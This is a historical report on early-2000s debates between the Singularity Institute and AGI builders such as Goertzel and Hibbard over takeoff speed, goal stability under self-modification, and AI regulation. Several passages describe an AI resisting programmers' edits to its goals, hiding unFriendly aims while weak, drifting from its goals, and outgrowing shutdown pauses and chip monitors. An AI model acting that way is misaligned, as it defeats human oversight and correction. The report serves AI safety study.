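# Objections from AGI builders to the Singularity Institute's first-try requirement, 2001 to 2008

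## What the Singularity Institute required and who disputed it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit, in July 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Institute aimed to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn and reason across domains as people do, and to make sure that the machine would be good for people. Yudkowsky, the Institute's main writer, used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI designed so that its goals are, and remain, good for people.

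Between 2001 and 2008 the Institute argued that the goals of a self-improving AI had to be right before it outgrew human control, because it might be impossible to fix them afterwards. Several people building or designing AGI disagreed. They expected to teach ethics to young machines and to correct mistakes as they found them. Much of the argument took place on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded to discuss the Singularity, the point at which technology creates minds smarter than human ones.

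The dispute concerned what both sides called a seed AI, an AI able to understand and improve its own design and so raise its own intelligence repeatedly. If each improvement makes the next one easier to find, progress might be very fast. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far greater intelligence that is too fast for people to intervene. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, put its length at days or hours. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, which is gradual enough for people to observe, test and regulate it. But people used "hard takeoff" loosely. Goertzel (2002), in an essay on the morality of AGI, reported that believers in a hard takeoff gave estimates from minutes to years, so two people could both expect one and still disagree about whether anyone would have time to intervene.

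### The 2001 design

*Creating Friendly AI* (version 1.0, 15 June 2001) was the Institute's fullest account of how to build such a machine, though Yudkowsky later abandoned the design. It starts by distinguishing supergoals, which the AI values for themselves, from subgoals, which have value only because the AI predicts that they will lead to a supergoal. In Yudkowsky's worked example, an AI rates doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94, so A is worth the difference, 14.81. If an event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the goal behind A loses value and A is then worth only 10.06, the value of E falls to 8.35 without any reprogramming.

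Friendliness was to be the only supergoal. Even self-improvement would be a subgoal, worth pursuing because a more capable AI could do more good if it was still Friendly. Yudkowsky warned programmers who wanted the AI to concentrate on improving itself against making self-improvement a second supergoal with a large weight. That would give the AI a reason to improve itself that did not depend on any benefit to people. He said they should instead ask why they wanted the improvement and give the AI that reason.

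He did not think anyone could write Friendliness down as a list of rules. He separated its content (the right decision in a given case) from its acquisition (the AI's ability to learn that content) and its structure (a goal system that makes the AI seek out the learning). In principle, he thought, programmers might supply the content just by answering the AI's questions about hypothetical cases and real decisions. Structure was the problem unique to Friendly AI, because an ordinary goal system gives an AI a motive to resist correction. Suppose an AI has supergoals G1, G2 and G3, and a programmer tries to delete G3. The AI's future self will work for all three goals if it blocks the change, but only for G1 and G2 if it doesn't. Blocking the programmer therefore serves its current goals better, which gives it a reason to resist even without a survival instinct or ill will.

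Yudkowsky's remedy, which he called external reference semantics, was to make the AI uncertain about its own supergoals. It would treat them as hypotheses about what Friendliness really is, and treat the programmers' statements as evidence. In one of his examples, the AI thinks an action X is probably Friendly, because X is Friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds. The programmer would mistakenly call X unFriendly in only 9 of those 90,000 worlds, but would very likely call it unFriendly in the other 10,000. When the AI reads "X is unFriendly", the odds that the statement is true are therefore thousands to nine, and the AI has reason under its own goals to change its mind.

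Yudkowsky used a series of comic dialogues to show how cruder fixes fail. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. When he patches the AI to aim at his satisfaction with its goals, it offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. In the version Yudkowsky wanted, the AI remembers having been wrong about its goals before, judges that a ten-second delay matters little compared with obliterating the Midwest, and asks the programmer before acting.

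External reference semantics could correct the AI's goals but not the machinery it used to weigh them. Yudkowsky considered a flaw in that machinery unfixable if the AI had no way to represent it. So he also wanted the AI to understand that its design came from the programmers' intentions, and that a mistake might have distorted them along the way. Programmers had to build in this understanding while they could still change the AI from outside.

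He also proposed an automatic pause for a primitive self-improving program that makes about 1,000 improvements on an average day. If 50,000 occurred within 24 hours, a counter would page the programmers, save the program and shut it down. He admitted that this would miss a takeoff that showed only in the quality of the improvements, or one that reached general intelligence within the first 50,000. For a mature AI that could examine its own code, the pause would have to be one the AI itself saw reason to accept.

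### The argument in five premises

None of these texts sets out the Institute's argument as a list, so the five premises below are a reconstruction. Goertzel later complained, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), that anyone who wanted a clear version of the argument had to construct it. "First-try requirement" is this report's label for what the premises add up to, not the Institute's term. The closest phrase in *Creating Friendly AI* is "Get it right the first time", which appears in a table of "conservative" assumptions. Yudkowsky used "conservative" as a bridge engineer would, to mean planning for ten times the expected traffic. Under this assumption, the first version to surpass human intelligence must have zero nonrecoverable errors. Recoverable errors are allowed. Yudkowsky thought programmer error nearly certain, and much of the design therefore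 concerns recovering from it.

1. Growth may outrun human correction. In 2001 Yudkowsky planned for a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, and he thought a very rapid one the likeliest outcome as well as the safest assumption. What sets it off, he argued, is the amount of computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting its own code. Neither has any connection with how much the AI has learned about Friendliness, so the takeoff might begin before the teaching was finished. Work on Friendliness therefore "has to be done before the point where transhumanity is reached", transhumanity being intelligence well above the human level. Replying to a critic two years later, Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, confined his worry to AIs capable of a hard takeoff. Powerful programs that could not improve themselves rapidly were, he allowed, perhaps a matter for ordinary politics.

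2. Errors in goals may persist or grow through self-modification. An AI that is certain of a mistaken supergoal has the same motive to protect it as the AI with G1, G2 and G3. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," Yudkowsky wrote in 2001. Three years later Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, described two opposite routes to disaster. A system that rewrites itself without holding its target fixed may end up aiming at anything. A system that holds its target perfectly fixed will preserve whatever mistake the programmers made in choosing it. He thought that keeping the target fixed was relatively straightforward in theory. The hard part was to design a framework for a target that would not automatically wipe out the human species.

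3. Good behaviour while the AI is weak does not show that its goals are right. An AI that stays Friendly when it has advanced nanotechnology at its disposal would probably be Friendly in charge of city traffic, Yudkowsky wrote, "but perhaps not the other way around". A minivan can cross a bridge made for tanks; a tank may not be able to cross a bridge made for minivans. His conservative assumptions also included an AI that could probably hide unFriendly thoughts if it tried. The examples from 2004 need no deceit at all. An AI trained to make humans smile, he suggested, may acquire a goal "satisfied by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces". As long as such an AI has no means of making smiley faces in bulk, it has to get its smiles from people, and its trainers will see exactly what they hoped to see.

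4. So people must understand beforehand what makes goals right. In 2001 this meant mainly understanding the structure, since an AI with a sound structure could fill in and repair the content. By 2003 Yudkowsky was asking for more. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" and wanted a theory stated entirely in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI's senses and the computations it knew how to perform. No guidelines of his could make a project safe, he wrote, unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them from scratch. In 2004 the first item on his list of ways to wipe out humanity was to probe around for a few things that work, "not necessarily understanding why they work", and tack them together. Growing computing power would make that easier. It would not help with Friendliness at all.

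5. So no project should proceed to AGI without that understanding. The early texts support this least firmly. In 2001 Yudkowsky opposed both regulating AI research and giving it up. He advised commercial projects to add each structural feature one step before they needed it and to start with the tenth of the content that did nine tenths of the work. His sternest passage concerned Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could modify one another. When Lenat switched it on, "the sole safeguard was the impossibility of a hard takeoff". The physicists of the Manhattan Project had at least taken seriously a chance, allegedly three in a million, that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere. By 2003 Yudkowsky was calling anyone who tried to build an AI around profit or military power a threat, on the ground that such people lacked the understanding needed to avoid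 destroying the world. He also came to think that he had been too relaxed himself. Looking back in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled that even after he took up Friendly AI he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure".

The first three premises rely on the word "may", so a critic could object that a slow takeoff was far more likely. Yudkowsky had an answer that held even if the critic was right. An AI running a city's traffic could put a few million lives at risk, whereas an AI with strong nanotechnology could put billions at risk. By strict arithmetic, he reckoned, even a 0.1% chance of the larger case should weigh as much as certainty of the smaller one. He did not hold himself to the arithmetic, but he thought stakes should count alongside probabilities in deciding what to prepare for. In the email *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, sent before *Creating Friendly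 AI* came out, Yudkowsky had already described this as his plan for responding to Goertzel, who at that time expected AI to grow slowly within a human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that the fast case was likelier or, failing that, that it made sense to overdesign for it.

That answer addresses speed much better than the rest. Designing for a fast takeoff is an easy precaution only if somebody knows how to do it. Someone who thinks that understanding comes from building and watching young AGIs can accept the possibilities raised in the first three premises and still reject the last two.

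### The people who disagreed

Ben Goertzel was chief technology officer of Webmind, an AI company, when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared, and afterwards led the work on an AGI system called Novamente. The document opens by quoting him calling it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Less than a year later, he still treated a hard takeoff as plausible but judged that the document's goal system was very unlikely to survive repeated, drastic self-modification.

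Peter Voss ran Adaptive A.I., another company trying to build AGI. Yudkowsky listed an essay by Voss, *Ethics for Transhumans*, as one of only two web pages worth reading specifically on Friendly AI. Goertzel credited conversations with both men for many of the ideas in his 2002 essay, but said neither fully agreed with it.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, designed AI on paper and had written a book with his own analysis of how to make it safe. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, posted to the SL4 mailing list and another list on AGI, Hibbard (2003) objected that the Institute ignored politics, left its key terms undefined and neglected reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns which actions to take from signals of reward and punishment. Hibbard and Yudkowsky were still arguing in June 2006. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006)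 wrote that he had singled out Hibbard for criticism in a chapter because Hibbard had published his mistakes, though other researchers had made similar ones.

Both sides planned to combine programming with teaching, so their dispute was not over which of the two should give a machine its ethics. Yudkowsky wrote that once the structure was in place, teaching Friendliness was "essentially the same as teaching any other skill". When Hibbard complained that the Institute left the values for the AI's early learning to its programmers, Yudkowsky conceded that a theory of Friendly AI was not finished until it specified how to teach the AI. Goertzel wanted to wire very abstract values, such as the creation of new patterns, directly into Novamente, and to teach it about life and human happiness through experience.

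Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about how much had to be right before anyone could rely on teaching an AI. Yudkowsky thought the AI's structure had to be right first. In one of his examples, a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling. He wanted the AI to learn from the correction that what matters is the programmer's meaning, and that the typed characters are only a clue to it. An AI whose goal was the praise itself could go through this and every later lesson and learn only how to get more praise. Goertzel required less in advance. He wanted a few general values with a fair chance of lasting, and he expected to learn the rest from experiments with moderately intelligent AGIs still below the human level. Until such machines existed, he wrote, definitive claims about the correct route to a moral AGI would be "badly out of place".

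## Whether growth would be slow enough to catch mistakes

Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about the speed of growth before *Creating Friendly AI* existed. In *'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians list, an email forum for futurists, that Goertzel expected slow growth within a human economy. By then, the two had put off a fuller discussion until each could read the other's design documents.

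Goertzel thought that an AI that had to take part in an economy would depend on people's cooperation whatever its goals were, and that if the first version went wrong, somebody could shut it down. Yudkowsky's 2001 table of assumptions includes both ideas as ones that a cautious forecaster might believe but a cautious designer should not rely on.

In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Yudkowsky explained why he expected growth to be fast. He allowed for a long period of adding computers and fiddling with the code before anything dramatic happened, but then some breakthrough would start to feed on itself. He argued that technology already moved by breakthroughs and bottlenecks, and that positive feedback makes even smooth curves sharp. Writing and the printing press had each helped people think and sharply shortened the time-scale of what followed. He saw no reason to expect the path from human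 to superhuman AI to be "slow and smooth".

This is a good argument that growth would accelerate, but it doesn't specify how fast. Writing and printing took centuries to have their effects. Growth that looks sudden on a historical timescale can still leave engineers years to act.

Goertzel said much the same in his 2002 essay. In theory, he wrote, an AGI of roughly human level that rewrites its own code to become smarter should grow exponentially, but nobody could estimate the exponent, and some unforeseen limit might stop the growth altogether. He still thought a hard takeoff was plausible enough to make the morality of AGI more urgent. If Yudkowsky had described Goertzel's earlier view correctly, Goertzel's position had moved closer to Yudkowsky's in under two years.

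On 23 May 2003, during a long SL4 argument over Hibbard's critique of the Institute, Goertzel proposed that the two camps disagreed mainly about speed (quoted in Hibbard 2003, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). He wrote that some people thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely, given a radical insight in AI design and a favourable run of self-improvement, while others expected a gradual approach to real AI that would allow government regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel thought Hibbard's proposals suited the gradual case and much of the Institute's work suited the sudden one. He himself expected "a semi-hard takeoff, which doesn't really bring much reassurance".

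### Hibbard's case for years or decades

In his reply on 26 May, Hibbard agreed that intelligence would eventually rise very quickly to very high levels, a moment he called the singularity. But he expected a long soft takeoff first. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and that the singularity would follow them by years or even decades.

He began with grounding, the problem of connecting symbols to experience. He argued that a program can't reason intelligently about horses unless its word "horse" is tied to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses, and that its reasoning and planning must likewise grow out of learning. He thought that no research at the time was making real progress on this and that a solution would need much faster computers than AI researchers were using.

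If Hibbard was right, intelligent machines were a long way off, but the Institute's first premise is about what happens once they arrive. By his account, a project that has built a truly intelligent machine has already solved the grounding problem, so that problem can't slow the machine's growth afterwards. The wait for faster computers might even speed up that growth, since the project would have more computing power.

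Hibbard's other reasons do apply to the years after the first success. He expected difficult technical problems to keep arising, and he thought a machine would need to learn a great deal before it could use its intelligence well. Wisdom, as he used the word, requires many fine value judgements that only experience can teach, and people need decades to acquire it. A superintelligent machine might learn faster than a person but might also have more to learn, just as higher animals generally mature more slowly than lower ones.

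Yudkowsky assumed the reverse in 2001. He thought a cautious designer could not count on the AI needing human input or real-world experience while it changed its own architecture. He also listed the speed of transistors relative to neurons among the reasons an AI might improve very quickly by human standards.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky could both be partly right, because some kinds of experience come faster than others. A machine can write and test new code as fast as its hardware allows, but it must wait years to see how a childhood or a marriage turns out. Hibbard's argument is therefore strongest for judgement about people and weakest for programming, the skill that would drive a takeoff. Yudkowsky feared that an AI could become a superb programmer while its understanding of human beings was still immature.

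Voss (2006), another critic of the Institute, expected AGI sooner than Hibbard did. He held that no fundamental technology still had to be invented and expected AGI in less than ten years, and his own company projected three to six years. Those dates passed without an AGI, as Hibbard would have predicted. But Hibbard could be right about when AGI arrives and still be wrong about how fast it grows afterwards.

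### How much a machine grows during a repair

Whether growth is slow enough depends on how long people need to fix a mistake. Suppose a project needs 13 weeks to repair a fault in its AI's goals and leaves the AI running in the meantime. If the AI's ability doubles every D weeks, it grows by a factor of 2^(13/D) before the repair is ready. Neither side used these figures, and treating ability as a single number is a simplification.

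| Time for ability to double | Growth during a 13-week repair |
|---|---|
| 18 months | about 12 percent |
| 3 months | 2-fold |
| 1 month | 8-fold |
| 1 week | 8,192-fold |

In the slowest case, the AI changes little between the engineers' examination and their repair. In the fastest, it changes so much that the repair no longer fits, and it may be able to resist being repaired. Goertzel's semi-hard takeoff can be pictured as a monthly doubling in ability. At that rate, an AI would become eight times as able during a three-month repair, which gives some idea of why he did not find the prospect reassuring.

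The engineers could switch the machine off while they worked, and Yudkowsky designed his automatic pause, described earlier, to give them that chance. But the 13 weeks begin only when somebody notices the fault. Suppose the AI that learned to value smiley faces, when its trainers meant human happiness, would have to become about a thousand times as able before it could manufacture the faces in bulk, which would take ten doublings. The trainers would see ten weeks of good behaviour before the disaster if its ability doubled every week, and 15 years if it doubled every 18 months. Slower growth would give them far longer to study the machine, but its behaviour would give them no particular reason to look for a fault.

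Slow growth helps most with mistakes that show early. Goertzel and Hibbard could use it to argue against the first premise, but they also needed reasons to think faults would show in young machines while people could still fix them, because a forecast of how fast machines would grow doesn't establish that.

### What it would cost to prepare for a fast rise

Yudkowsky's fallback argument was that a careful project should prepare for a hard takeoff even if it thought one unlikely. This advice is sound if preparing takes little extra work when growth turns out to be slow, and he gave an example where that seems true. He expected the first AIs to run on conventional parallel hardware, but he thought it fair to demand that a method for Friendliness also work on chips prone to radiation errors. If a flipped bit could destroy an AI's Friendliness, a redesign of its mind probably would too. Once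 the AI could modify itself, it could also write much of the error-tolerant code. He wanted programmers to "oversolve" the problem because, he said, there is always one surprise nobody has planned for.

Yudkowsky also saw that pessimistic planning could go too far, since an engineer can always choose assumptions so pessimistic that the problem has no solution. He wasn't sure that any amount of programming or training would have a lasting effect on a program that was stupid enough when it took off. He also thought that raising a population of AIs and letting them evolve would make Friendliness substantially harder. Somebody therefore has to decide which bad cases to plan for, and that requires some judgment of how likely they are.

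The builders thought Yudkowsky's precautions had serious drawbacks. Goertzel objected that the Institute's design might fail in the case it was meant for. He believed that minds naturally settle into a form with their most abstract values at the top. Friendliness to humans is a rather concrete value, so he thought that putting it at the top was "virtually guaranteeing a total upheaval" once the AI began to rewrite itself. He admitted that nobody had the science to work out the odds, and that he was guessing the danger was extremely high, just as Yudkowsky was guessing it was low. If Goertzel was right, a project that followed the Institute's advice would give up a sturdier set of values for a more fragile one. It would also commit to a design before there were any AGIs to test it on.

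Hibbard saw slow growth as a political problem because it would give many organisations time to build powerful AIs, and one carefully designed machine would not make the others safe. He also complained that the Institute's guidelines left words such as "valid" and "good" undefined, so a company or government could define them to suit itself and still comply. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation at close to 1.0.

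Yudkowsky's calculation about the 0.1% chance doesn't answer these objections. He assumed that a fast takeoff would put about a thousand times as many lives at risk as a slow one, but Hibbard's slow takeoff also ends in a singularity. If everyone's future is at stake at either speed, the thousandfold difference disappears and only the probability of each matters.

A little algebra shows what is left of the argument. Let p be the chance of a fast takeoff. Let r be the amount by which a precaution lowers the chance of disaster if the takeoff is fast, and c the amount by which it raises that chance if the takeoff is slow. With equal stakes, the precaution is worth taking when

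p × r > (1 − p) × c.

If, to use invented figures, p is 10% and r is 20 percentage points, the left side is 2 points. A precaution that made a slow takeoff 2.5 points more dangerous would then do more harm than good. If p is 90% and r is unchanged, the left side is 18 points, and the precaution is worth taking however much danger it adds in the slow case, because the right side cannot exceed 10 points.

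Overdesign was supposed to let the two sides cooperate without first settling how fast AI would grow. It could do this for error-tolerant code, which has almost no downside, so people who disagree about speed can still agree to write it. It couldn't do this for the measures they actually disputed. Hibbard in effect thought that leaving AI unregulated had a large downside, and Goertzel doubted that the Institute's goal system would help at all.

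### Hibbard's plan to use the time for regulation

Hibbard wanted governments to use a slow takeoff to regulate AI, and he made this the first point of his critique of 9 May 2003. He argued that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. The researchers with the key ideas might mean well, but they would publish or sell those ideas, or a government would seize them, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. Corporations would then build AIs to value profit, and governments would build them to value political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected government and an agency with enforcement powers, could make these organisations protect everyone else.

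*Creating Friendly AI* had dismissed that route. Yudkowsky expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable", and he relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers.

In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day that there was no reason to fight over an AI's values. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as well give it values representing the whole species, while anyone who didn't would get a machine that did something nobody had asked for. People competing to choose the values were therefore "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He then listed and rejected six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics. Hibbard responded on each of the six on 11 May.

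| Assumption Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He had never said "short-term". Understanding long-term effects is a key property of intelligence. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power depends on algorithms as well. Powerful organisations will get hold of the essential ones, because important algorithms have never stayed secret for long. |
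| There is no seed AI, rapid self-improvement, hard takeoff or "first" AI. | "Where did this come from?" His book discusses the training of young AIs and how AIs evolve. |
| AI morality is an easy problem, and anyone can make an AI that does anything. | He had never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | People expect them to do this for nuclear power. It won't be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
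| Officials can understand the choices that matter, and society's conflict of interest over them outweighs differences in developers' competence. | An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense. One built for military victory may kill many people. |

As Hibbard said, he did not hold several of these views. The third is harder to dismiss. Training and evolution can happen at any speed, so his answer left unclear whether he expected a hard takeoff. In his post of 26 May, he wrote that he expected self-improving machines and a singularity, but with years or decades of warning. Yudkowsky was worried only about AIs capable of a hard takeoff, so the two men were largely giving advice about different kinds of machines.

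Hibbard accepted that his case for regulation depended on the singularity coming slowly enough for the public and government to react. He thought they would certainly act if they had time, because science fiction had prepared people to fear AI and they would not tolerate it unregulated any more than they would nuclear power. He considered a complete ban impossible, since people would want the wealth and freedom from work that AI could bring. He also didn't want rules in 2003, when nothing close to real intelligence existed, because he thought they would do more harm than good.

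One objection was that regulation would slow down honest projects and let outlaws build intelligent machines first. Hibbard replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a frightened public might get its government to fund safe AI on an enormous scale (the US federal budget was then about $2.3 trillion a year). He also thought the first intelligent machines were unlikely to stay secret for long in an open society with many whistle-blowers.

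He had more trouble with the objection that AIs would soon be designing successors too complex for any inspector to understand. He answered that by then people could trust safe AIs to design more intelligent ones and to check each other's work. But this only postpones the first-try requirement. Once inspectors can no longer follow the designs, the outcome depends on whether the last generation they did understand has the right values. A slow takeoff gives people more attempts before that point but doesn't keep them from reaching it.

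### The draft regulation

Yudkowsky replied on 26 May with a challenge that he said no advocate of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. Hibbard posted a draft three days later, warning that he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement and that professionals would have to refine it.

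His rule covered any machine that could perform at least N operations per second and that learned, meaning that its responses to inputs changed over time. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as the only thing its learning rewarded. He guessed from various experts' opinions that N might be 10^15. He wanted a figure low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a person and high enough to leave out ordinary computing. Harmless learning programs that needed more power could apply for an exemption. The rule would have had little effect in 2003. The supercomputer he gave as an example of where machine intelligence would first appear ran at 4 × 10^13 operations per second, a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

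Hibbard described a strict and a looser way to regulate learning machines above the threshold. Under the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build them, though it might run several competing designs. The authorities would control everyone else through computer chips, because chips are everywhere but few factories make them. Every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N would contain a monitor, which would stop the chip if it detected that the chip was part of a large cluster working on one tightly connected problem without an inspection certificate. Alternatively, governments could restrict the sale of such chips to inspected computing centres. Police would recruit informers inside illegal projects, and treaties would set up international inspectors like those for nuclear energy. The looser version added licences for private projects. Inspectors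 would work inside the design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the machine complied.

Hibbard listed several "wild cards" that could upset the plan. One was that Goertzel's Novamente might reach human-level intelligence on just 10^11 operations per second, which is a ten-thousandth of Hibbard's threshold and low enough to run on a single chip that anyone could still buy. A cap on computing power restrains an AI that grows by using more of it, but a seed AI improves its own design and might become much more capable without ever approaching the cap. This weakness matters most in a fast takeoff. Hibbard admitted that no plan could meet every contingency and that strategy would have to adapt.

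Hibbard quoted Yudkowsky as objecting that tiny mannequins with happy faces would satisfy the value that the rule would write into law. Yudkowsky also said he would ban Hibbard's kind of architecture if he were in the business of passing regulations. Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would make AI safe "by eliminating intelligence".

The argument then turned to who could be trusted to decide. Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was dangerous because it was "not capable of understanding how little it knows". In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, another list member, Samantha (2003), opposed trusting the general public. She wrote that most of them believed in demons and couldn't find Iraq on a map. Hibbard said people would have to choose between their elected representatives and the Institute. He later compared the Institute's attitude to that of Marxists he had argued with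 in the 1960s and 1970s.

Hibbard had met half of the challenge by naming a rule that officials could try to enforce. Whether the rule would make a safe singularity more likely depended on whether human happiness was safe to reward. If it wasn't, the law would force every project to make the same mistake. The chip monitors, licences and inspectors didn't depend on that choice of value, and the objections Hibbard quoted didn't address them. A government could have adopted them while the argument about values went on.

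Neither side changed its position afterwards. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006), Hibbard complained that a conference on the singularity had no speaker in favour of regulation. He still thought it very unlikely that the Institute's AI would take over before governments had time to react. Takeoff speed was central to the 2008 debate on the future of AI between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one project would suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world. Goertzel still rejected the Institute's premises, including a probable hard takeoff, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

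### Speed and regulation in late 2026

Researchers now have evidence on some of the questions that both sides had to guess about. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that publicly available models were rapidly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills were getting harder to measure.

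METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that recent progress was roughly twice as fast as before and attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to the research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the findings as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research. He considered them only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might hold it back.

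Hibbard's forecast that intelligent machines would alarm the public and rouse politicians has held up well. In September 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that a Republican and a Democratic senator were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on advanced AI before Congress, none of them yet law. One, the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal agency limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues considered a very long wait at the current pace of AI progress.

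## Whether good goals would survive self-modification

Slow growth gives people time to correct an AI only while they can still understand and change it. After that, the AI redesigns itself, perhaps thousands of times, and people are left with whatever goals it ends up with. The Institute feared that mistakes in those goals might last or grow. It also thought that an AI with good goals would protect those goals.

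### Why a Friendly AI would try to stay Friendly

Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in August 1999. Another writer had suggested that a superintelligence might find self-destruction the easiest goal to pursue, since a random action is more likely to destroy a mind than to strengthen it. Yudkowsky replied that rational systems are stable, or at least more stable than irrational ones.

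*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) gave a reason to expect good goals to survive self-modification. It describes a "cleanly causal" goal system, which contains only decisions, supergoals and beliefs about what leads to what. With Friendliness as the only supergoal, the AI has to judge a change to its own code like any other action, by predicting how Friendly the results will be. If a rewrite would double its speed but make it stop caring about children, the AI would reject it or look for one without that defect, because it cares about children now. The same reasoning, which here works in people's favour, led the AI with three supergoals to resist a programmer who wanted to delete one.

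Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that any intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions pursue them too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues responded to his argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), raising the opposite possibility that a highly intelligent system might swap its goals for easier ones and so escape its designers' control. The outcome depends on which goals the AI uses to judge the swap. An AI that wants to cure malaria has no reason to take up counting to ten instead if it judges the change by how many cases its successor will prevent. But it does have a reason if it judges the change by how fully its successor will satisfy whatever goal it then has, because that goal is easy to achieve. The Institute's argument therefore works only for an AI that judges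 changes by its present goals.

Yudkowsky did not want those goals frozen, however. He thought that if a later researcher wrote *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a better underlying philosophy, a perfect Friendly AI would redesign itself to match. He also imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller should send cars to whichever side is safer. If new evidence made it switch sides, an observer might mistake the change in its beliefs for a change in its goals.

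The AI had to accept some changes to its idea of Friendliness and reject others. Yudkowsky noticed that sensitivity to philosophical context might make an AI's morality more fragile, but he put that trade-off aside while describing the ideal.

### How small errors could compound

Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to describe Novamente's goal system, and on 8 March 2002 Goertzel posted a rough draft of a section from his book on the project (Goertzel 2002, *Novamente goal system*). Novamente had no built-in hierarchy of goals, but Goertzel thought programmers could approximate Yudkowsky's design by constantly feeding activation to a goal called MaximizeFriendliness and encouraging the system to treat its other goals as subgoals of that one. He doubted that this arrangement would last.

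Goertzel's objection begins with an AI that is trying to stay Friendly as it rewrites itself. In one rewrite it makes a small mistake and becomes slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. Goertzel thought such a mistake was almost inevitable. The AI then uses its damaged judgement to plan the next rewrite, so it may approve a change it would once have rejected, and that change may damage its judgement further. The AI keeps aiming to be Friendly, but it becomes more and more wrong about what that means.

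Goertzel added that the AI's notion of Friendliness might also drift through a series of successful rewrites, without any identifiable error. One precaution would be to give the AI another goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change substantially. He thought this would be very difficult to ensure, because every concept in a mind gets its meaning from the others. To take a made-up example, an AI might keep the definition "helping people get what they would choose" but start to count its own prediction of a choice as the choice itself. It could then follow the same definition without ever consulting anyone again.

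Goertzel allowed that a superhuman Novamente might discover how to keep the whole meaning of Friendliness fixed. But he pointed out that its notion of Friendliness might have drifted well before then, in which case it would preserve the wrong notion.

Repair can greatly increase how much of an AI's original goal survives repeated rewrites. If each rewrite kept 99 percent of the goal, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 37 percent (0.99^100) would remain after 100 rewrites. If the AI repaired nine tenths of each loss, each rewrite would keep 99.9 percent, and about 90 percent would remain. The table shows these two cases and two other ways of limiting the loss, for up to 1,000 rewrites.

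| What happens to the 1 percent loss | Left after 100 rewrites | Left after 1,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| The AI repairs nothing | 37% | 0.004% |
| The AI repairs nine tenths of each new loss | 90% | 37% |
| Each loss is half the size of the one before | 98% | 98% |
| The AI repairs nine tenths of everything lost so far | 99.9% | 99.9% |

An AI that repairs most of the damage each self-modification does to its goal only slows the goal's decline. The goal lasts if the AI's errors shrink quickly as it gets smarter, or if it keeps comparing itself with its original version instead of its latest one. Goertzel understood Yudkowsky to be counting on smaller errors. On this reading, an AI clever enough to rewrite itself in a sophisticated way would reason too well for its notion of Friendliness to degenerate. Goertzel's own intuition was "not so clear on this point".

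Yudkowsky's external reference semantics resembles the last row. The AI would keep checking its goals against what the programmers meant, which its rewrites cannot change. But it would still have to interpret what they tell it using the same shifting concepts. Yudkowsky and Goertzel therefore disagreed about whether a self-modifying AI could recognise its losses and would go on repairing them.

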